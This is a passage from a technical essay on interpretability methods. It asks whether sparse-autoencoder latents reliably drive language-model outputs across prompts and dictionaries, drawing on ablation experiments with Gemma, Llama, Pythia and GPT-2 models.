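The formula isn't valid if an evaluator checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good. Asiaee handles this case with confidence sequences, which hold at every n at once. The simplest version replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which widens the margin after 738 tests from 0.05 to about 0.11. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments on digit classifiers and the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. Some apparent differences between methods in those experiments had no statistical support.

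Data can't show that the rejected features do nothing, but it can limit how often removing them changes the model's answer. If removing them together changed the answer on none of 300 randomly chosen prompts, an exact binomial bound puts the true rate of changed answers below 1% with 95% confidence. Measuring changes too small to alter the answer would require a different score.

The same split can give very different results, all of them correct, depending on the declared interventions. Suppose someone keeps only feature a in the five-feature model and starts with everything on. If each test removes one rejected feature, y never falls, so any number of tests will show no effect. If each test removes every rejected feature independently with probability p, y falls by 1 whenever c and d are both removed, so the average fall is p², which is 0.01 for p = 0.1 and 0.25 for p = 0.5. Removing all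 the rejected features together lowers y by 1.

An evaluator who suspects that certain features back each other up can also test them together more often without changing the claim. Asiaee's method weights each result by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the one actually used. With p = 0.1, suppose the evaluator follows the declared distribution half the time and removes c and d together the other half. Both are then removed in 50.5% of tests instead of 1%, so each of those results has a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. The weighted average is still 0.01, but the evaluator sees the backup within the first few runs.

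## Whether the split holds across prompts and feature dictionaries

A bound like Asiaee's covers only the prompts that the evaluator declares. This restriction hardly matters if a feature has about the same effect on every prompt, and one can then call it a driver without qualification. If the effect changes in size or sign between prompts, one has to say for which prompt and output the feature is a driver. Whether a latent is a driver may also depend on the dictionary, since another SAE trained on the same layer can describe the same activation vector with different latents.

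### Effects that cancel out

Suppose the output is

y = g(2h − 1) + 0.2k,

where g and k are features that can be on or off, and h is a property of the prompt that is on half the time. Turning g on raises y by 1 when h is on and lowers it by 1 when h is off. Turning k on always raises y by 0.2. The last column below divides the size of the average effect by the average size of the effect.

| Feature | Average effect | Average size of effect | Consistency |
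|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| k | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Splitting the features by average effect, with a cut-off of 0.1, gives k as the only driver, while splitting them by average size, with a cut-off of 0.5, gives only g. Suppressing g will raise the output on half the prompts and lower it on the other half. An engineer can see this from the consistency score but not from either list of drivers.

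The average size of a feature's effects ignores their signs, so positive and negative errors add up instead of cancelling as they do in an average effect. Almost any edit to a language model changes its logits slightly, so a large average size means little unless it is compared with the average size for random features.

### The same latent in many contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures how a latent's effect varies in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers took three SAEs for one layer, each with about 65,000 latents, and removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active. To keep the reconstruction error out of the comparison, they ran the later layers once on the full reconstruction x̂ and once on the reconstruction without the latent:

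Δ = F(x̂ − zⱼdⱼ) − F(x̂).

Here F returns the logits of all tokens, so Δ has one entry per vocabulary token. The edit is always along dⱼ, but later layers can turn it into a different Δ on each prompt. Scaling each Δ to length 1 gives a direction v, and the average of vᵢ·vₖ over all pairs of contexts measures how well the directions agree. The average is 1 if removal always shifts the logits in the same direction. For a feature like g it is close to 0, as it is for unrelated directions. The researchers therefore also tested whether the effects lay along one line but in opposite directions, fell into several groups, or stayed within a few dimensions.

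They compared value-like and pointer-like latents, terms borrowed from programming. A value-like latent represents fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like latent takes part in an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as repeating the word that followed a phrase the last time the phrase appeared.

To find value-like latents, they searched for a small set that controls which country the model names for a city. Swapping in those latents' activities from a prompt about Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other attributes, such as the city's language. As pointer-like latents, they chose those active on at least 90% of the examples in one of four tasks: copying from random words, applying labels defined in the prompt, completing rules about made-up categories, and translating words. Translation is a mixed case because it also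 draws on what the model knows about the languages.

The table combines the three SAEs and counts a pointer-like latent once for each task that selected it.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like latents | Value-like latents |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| One line, with both signs | 0 | 14 |
| Several separate directions | 0 | 12 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| No simple pattern | 233 | 8,549 |
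| Total with enough effects to classify | 239 | 10,632 |

Fewer than 0.3% of the classified latents had effects in one consistent direction. Clean reversals like g's were even rarer. Most latents' effects varied in more complicated ways.

Pointer-like latents can still have a dependable role. Removing nine of them together from one SAE lowered accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the chosen sets lowered accuracy more than removing random ones in all twelve combinations of task and SAE. A latent that helps the model copy a word has to support "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so its effects on the whole vocabulary must differ between prompts. But if the output is the logit of whichever word is correct, the same latent may raise it every time. Part of the inconsistency therefore comes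 from the choice of output. However, the accuracy tests support a dependable role only for sets of latents, and a single latent might help on some prompts and hurt on others.

The evidence that the two kinds of latent differ is weaker than the evidence that consistent directions are rare. To be included, a latent needed effects in only eight contexts, and the researchers counted up to eight dimensions as "a few". Eight effects cannot span more than eight dimensions, so a latent with only eight would always fall within that limit. A latent active in a handful of similar contexts may therefore look more orderly than one active on nearly every prompt. The value-like group may contain more such latents, since another 8,750 in that group had effects in fewer than eight contexts.

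### Latents that predict wrong answers

Nourbakhsh and colleagues asked whether latents that predict errors could also correct them. They used a single output, the margin of the right answer over the strongest wrong one. They studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, using two layers of each and two dictionaries per layer. The questions came from eight multiple-choice datasets covering common sense, popular misconceptions, science, medicine, academic subjects and fact-checking. They wrote the questions in three templates and varied the order of the answers.

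Probes on the final token's latents predicted errors to some extent. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, they gave the wrong one the higher error score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But a latent may predict errors only because it responds to the form of the question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore scored each latent for four possible artefacts:

- Its activity depends on which letter is correct, even within versions of the same question.
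- Its activity depends on the template.
- Its activity changes when only the order of the answers changes.
- Its activity follows the topic, length or wording of the text.

They converted each of the four scores to a percentile among the latents tested in the same setting and took the highest as the latent's artefact risk. Latents with a risk above 0.80 failed. Because percentiles are relative, about a fifth of the latents exceed this limit on each score, however weak the dependence is. If the four scores were unrelated, about 59% of the latents (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail.

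This screen and several other requirements reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. One of the others applied the consistency ratio from the table for g and k to the probes' weights, with a minimum of 0.60. Five equally weighted probes would just meet this minimum if four agreed on the sign. This requirement selects latents with a consistent association, but their effects may not be consistent.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues used direct logit attribution to choose 55 latents from the 300 candidates with the strongest evidence. They had found these latents at token positions identifiable without the answer key: the question, the answer options, the final token of the prompt, and any reasoning the model generated. But they did use the key to choose the latents, because they trained the probes to predict errors and the attribution scores compared correct answer letters with incorrect ones.

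They then edited one latent at a time on separate test questions, using zero ablation, mean ablation, and steering by one, two or four standard deviations.

| Latents and tokens edited | Interventions | Average change in margin | Average size of change | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, question | 21,110 | +0.002 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Random, question | 15,150 | −0.001 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
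| Selected, options | 20,170 | −0.005 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Random, options | 13,395 | −0.004 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Selected, final token | 2,500 | +0.016 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Random, final token | 9,950 | +0.007 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

On question and option tokens together, the selected latents moved the margin by 0.187 on average and the random ones by 0.146. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.014 to 0.067. After adjustment for the size of the edits and other differences, the selected latents had a clear advantage only on option tokens. On the final token, the random latents had the larger effect.

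The selected latents were of little use for correcting answers. The 41,280 interventions on question and option tokens corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct answers wrong. Each pairing of a latent with a prompt went through all five edits, and the 35 corrections came from only 14 pairings.

The changes average close to zero, but their average size does not, which resembles feature g. But these averages alone cannot show that any single latent's effect changes sign, because they combine latents that favour the right letter with latents that favour a wrong one. They also combine the effects of removing a latent and boosting it, which should usually be opposite.

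A better test is whether a latent's effect keeps its sign when the template or the order of the answers changes. On this test, the selected latents were not detectably more consistent than random ones. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the effects have no stable direction across changes that preserve the question's meaning. The comparison is good evidence that their selection did no better than chance at finding steady latents, but it doesn't establish how often an effect reverses. Stronger steering did not reliably produce larger effects either. On question and option tokens, the size of the effect grew at both increases in strength for only 51.8% of pairings.

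The adapted HalluSAE method moved the margin much more at the final token, but it corrected only five answers in 3,650 interventions. Its classifier used 711 units, each a latent in a particular model, layer and dictionary. Of these, 679 (95.5%) failed the artefact screen in every setting where the method had selected them. The expected rate for unrelated scores is 59%, so these latents seem to follow the form or content of the questions unusually closely. The HalluSAE latents tested at the final token were also active on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the selected latents tested there. This higher activity may partly explain both their artefact scores and their large effects.

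The screen removes latents that are unlikely to explain why the model gets a question wrong, so a latent it removes can still be a driver of the answer. For example, a latent that responds to the letter A may have a strong causal influence on which letter the model chooses.

### The same token in different dictionaries

Comparing dictionaries requires latents that stand for the same thing in each. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used latents tied to a single token. They looked for decoder directions much closer to one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input, than to any other token's. They studied six language models, with SAEs from three families with different training methods.

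They removed each latent wherever it was active in ordinary web text and measured the change in its token's logit at the model's output. They also measured the token's rank when the edited activation vector is read directly with the unembedding matrix, without running the later layers. They count the token as recovered if this rank is at most twice its rank before the removal, with an allowance for tokens near the top. "Recovered" is slightly misleading, because no later layer has run that could repair the change. A high recovery rate means that the rest of the activation vector already supported the token.

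The table leaves out GPT-2 small, in which they tested only one layer.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a larger fall in the logit than for random latents | Median change in the logit | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
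| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that a token's latent can be needed under one SAE family and locally redundant under another. LlamaScope latents look redundant because their tokens almost always keep their rank. The abstract describes this as a contrast on the same base model, but the researchers tested LlamaScope only on the Llama and DeepSeek models and the other two families only on Gemma models. A difference between the models could therefore explain the result.

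Whether a latent is labeled "redundant" also depends on the measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a latent lowered the token's logit by a median of 0.374, the largest median drop in any row, yet 98% of tokens kept their rank. A token whose logit is far above the others can keep its rank even after a large drop.

GemmaScope and BatchTopK allow a fairer comparison because they share two base models. On Gemma-3-1B, 91% of tokens recovered with GemmaScope and 68% with BatchTopK, but the two sets of latents covered different tokens. When Cho and colleagues matched latents by token and layer across both models, which gave 627 pairs, the recovery rates were 65.6% and 67.5%, with no reliable difference. Removing a BatchTopK latent still did more damage. It changed the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for GemmaScope, and disturbed the readings at later layers nearly twice as much.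 This evidence supports a difference in degree more than a division into needed and redundant latents.

Agreement between dictionaries varied with the type of token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the matched latents affected nearly the same number of later layers for 93% of pairs tied to code or mathematics, but for only 29% of pairs tied to function words. For the token "al" in one late layer, removal lowered the logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. The automatic description of the GemmaScope latent is "the word et", while the BatchTopK latent's description refers to the citation abbreviation "et al." Latents matched by token may therefore respond to different text.

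### Splitting and reconstruction error

Different dictionaries can give different splits even when the model, prompt and output are the same. Suppose a concept contributes 6u to the activation vector, where u is a direction, and each unit of u adds 0.5 to a logit. Three dictionaries might represent this contribution differently. The last column uses another output, which is 1 if at least 3 units of u are present and 0 otherwise.

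| Dictionary | How it describes 6u | Fall in the logit when one latent is removed | Fall in the yes-or-no output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | one latent with activity 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | two latents with activity 3 each | 1.5 | 0 |
| Third | one latent with activity 2, and 4u in the reconstruction error | 1 | 0 |

With the first dictionary, the latent is necessary for the yes-or-no output. With the second, the two latents back each other up, like c and d in the five-feature model, although the model itself has only one source of u. With the third, removing every latent that points along u still leaves 4 units in place. With a cut-off of 2 on the fall in the logit, we would find a driver in the first dictionary and none in the others.

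A dictionary can also split a concept into latents that are active on different prompts. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a latent in Pythia-70M that seemed to mark plural nouns for people, such as "children", rather than plural nouns in general. Such a latent could strongly affect sentences about people but have a small average effect over all sentences with plural nouns.

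An SAE trained on data from the five-feature model could instead merge c and d into one latent. Removing the merged latent lowers y from 3 to 2, so it counts as a driver, although removing either c or d alone leaves y unchanged. Merging a with b would produce a driver that includes the irrelevant feature b.

Cho and colleagues have some evidence that splitting content across latents weakens each latent's effect. In TopK SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average fall in a token's logit shrank from 0.152 to 0.036 as the number of latents allowed to be active at once rose from 25 to 100, which would make sense if more latents were sharing the same content. SAEs with a threshold for each latent showed no such trend when the average number of active latents rose from 14 to 95, so sharing is probably not the whole explanation. They also suggest that function words are common enough for several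 latents to share them. Removing those latents together in each dictionary would test this.

The reconstruction error can also hold a large part of a concept. In Qwen3-8B, it carried about three quarters of the signal for a probe that detected cheating on programming tests. Removing everything along the relevant direction from the activation vector, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their truth probe, avoids both problems if the researcher has found the right direction.

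Steering depends less on the dictionary than removal does. Adding s·dⱼ changes the activation vector by the same amount no matter which SAE supplied dⱼ. Removal subtracts zⱼdⱼ, and zⱼ depends on how the encoder divides the activation among its latents.

### Whether instability discredits the split

These results could mean that the split itself is unsound. People list drivers so that they can apply the list to untested prompts. If a latent's effect reverses when someone reorders the answers, or if another SAE produces a different list, the list reflects the test more than the model. The multiple-choice study is the best evidence for this reading, because changing the template or the order of the answers doesn't change the meaning of a question. The name latents in GPT-2 that lost about half their effect when Munigety reworded the prompts also support it.

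The other reading is that the split is sound but has to specify the context in which each feature drives the output. In the five-feature model, c raises y when d is off and does nothing when d is on. This description is complete and holds in both contexts, even though c's effect changes. Solinsky and Pakhomov report a similar case in Pythia-70M, where the model uses one latent to produce plural verbs only when other words stand between the subject and the verb, as in "the men in the park". Testing only sentences like "The children play" would make this latent look like a non-driver. Solinsky and Pakhomov also warn against testing a single pair of verbs, because a latent that affects the choice between "has" and "have" may have more to do with tense than with number.

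Any list of drivers will hold if its contexts are narrow enough, since in the extreme every prompt becomes its own context. A condition is informative only if someone can state it in advance and it predicts the effect on new prompts. "Words stand between the subject and the verb" can meet both requirements. For pointer-like latents, "supports whichever word the task requires" might also meet them, though so far the evidence covers only sets of latents. Nourbakhsh and colleagues identify no comparable condition for their 55 latents, so the first reading currently fits those latents better.

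Disagreement between dictionaries is harder to interpret. If removing all the latents that share a concept had the same effect in two dictionaries, the disagreement would only reflect how each one divides the concept. Cho and colleagues removed latents one at a time, so their results can't show whether it does. The close agreement on code and mathematics does suggest that some lists would carry over from one dictionary to another.

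Context dependence also undermines the list of non-drivers more than the list of drivers. A feature is causally relevant if it changes the output in even one setting, so testing more prompts can move a feature from the non-drivers to the drivers but not back, even if its effect disappears or changes sign on most of the new prompts.
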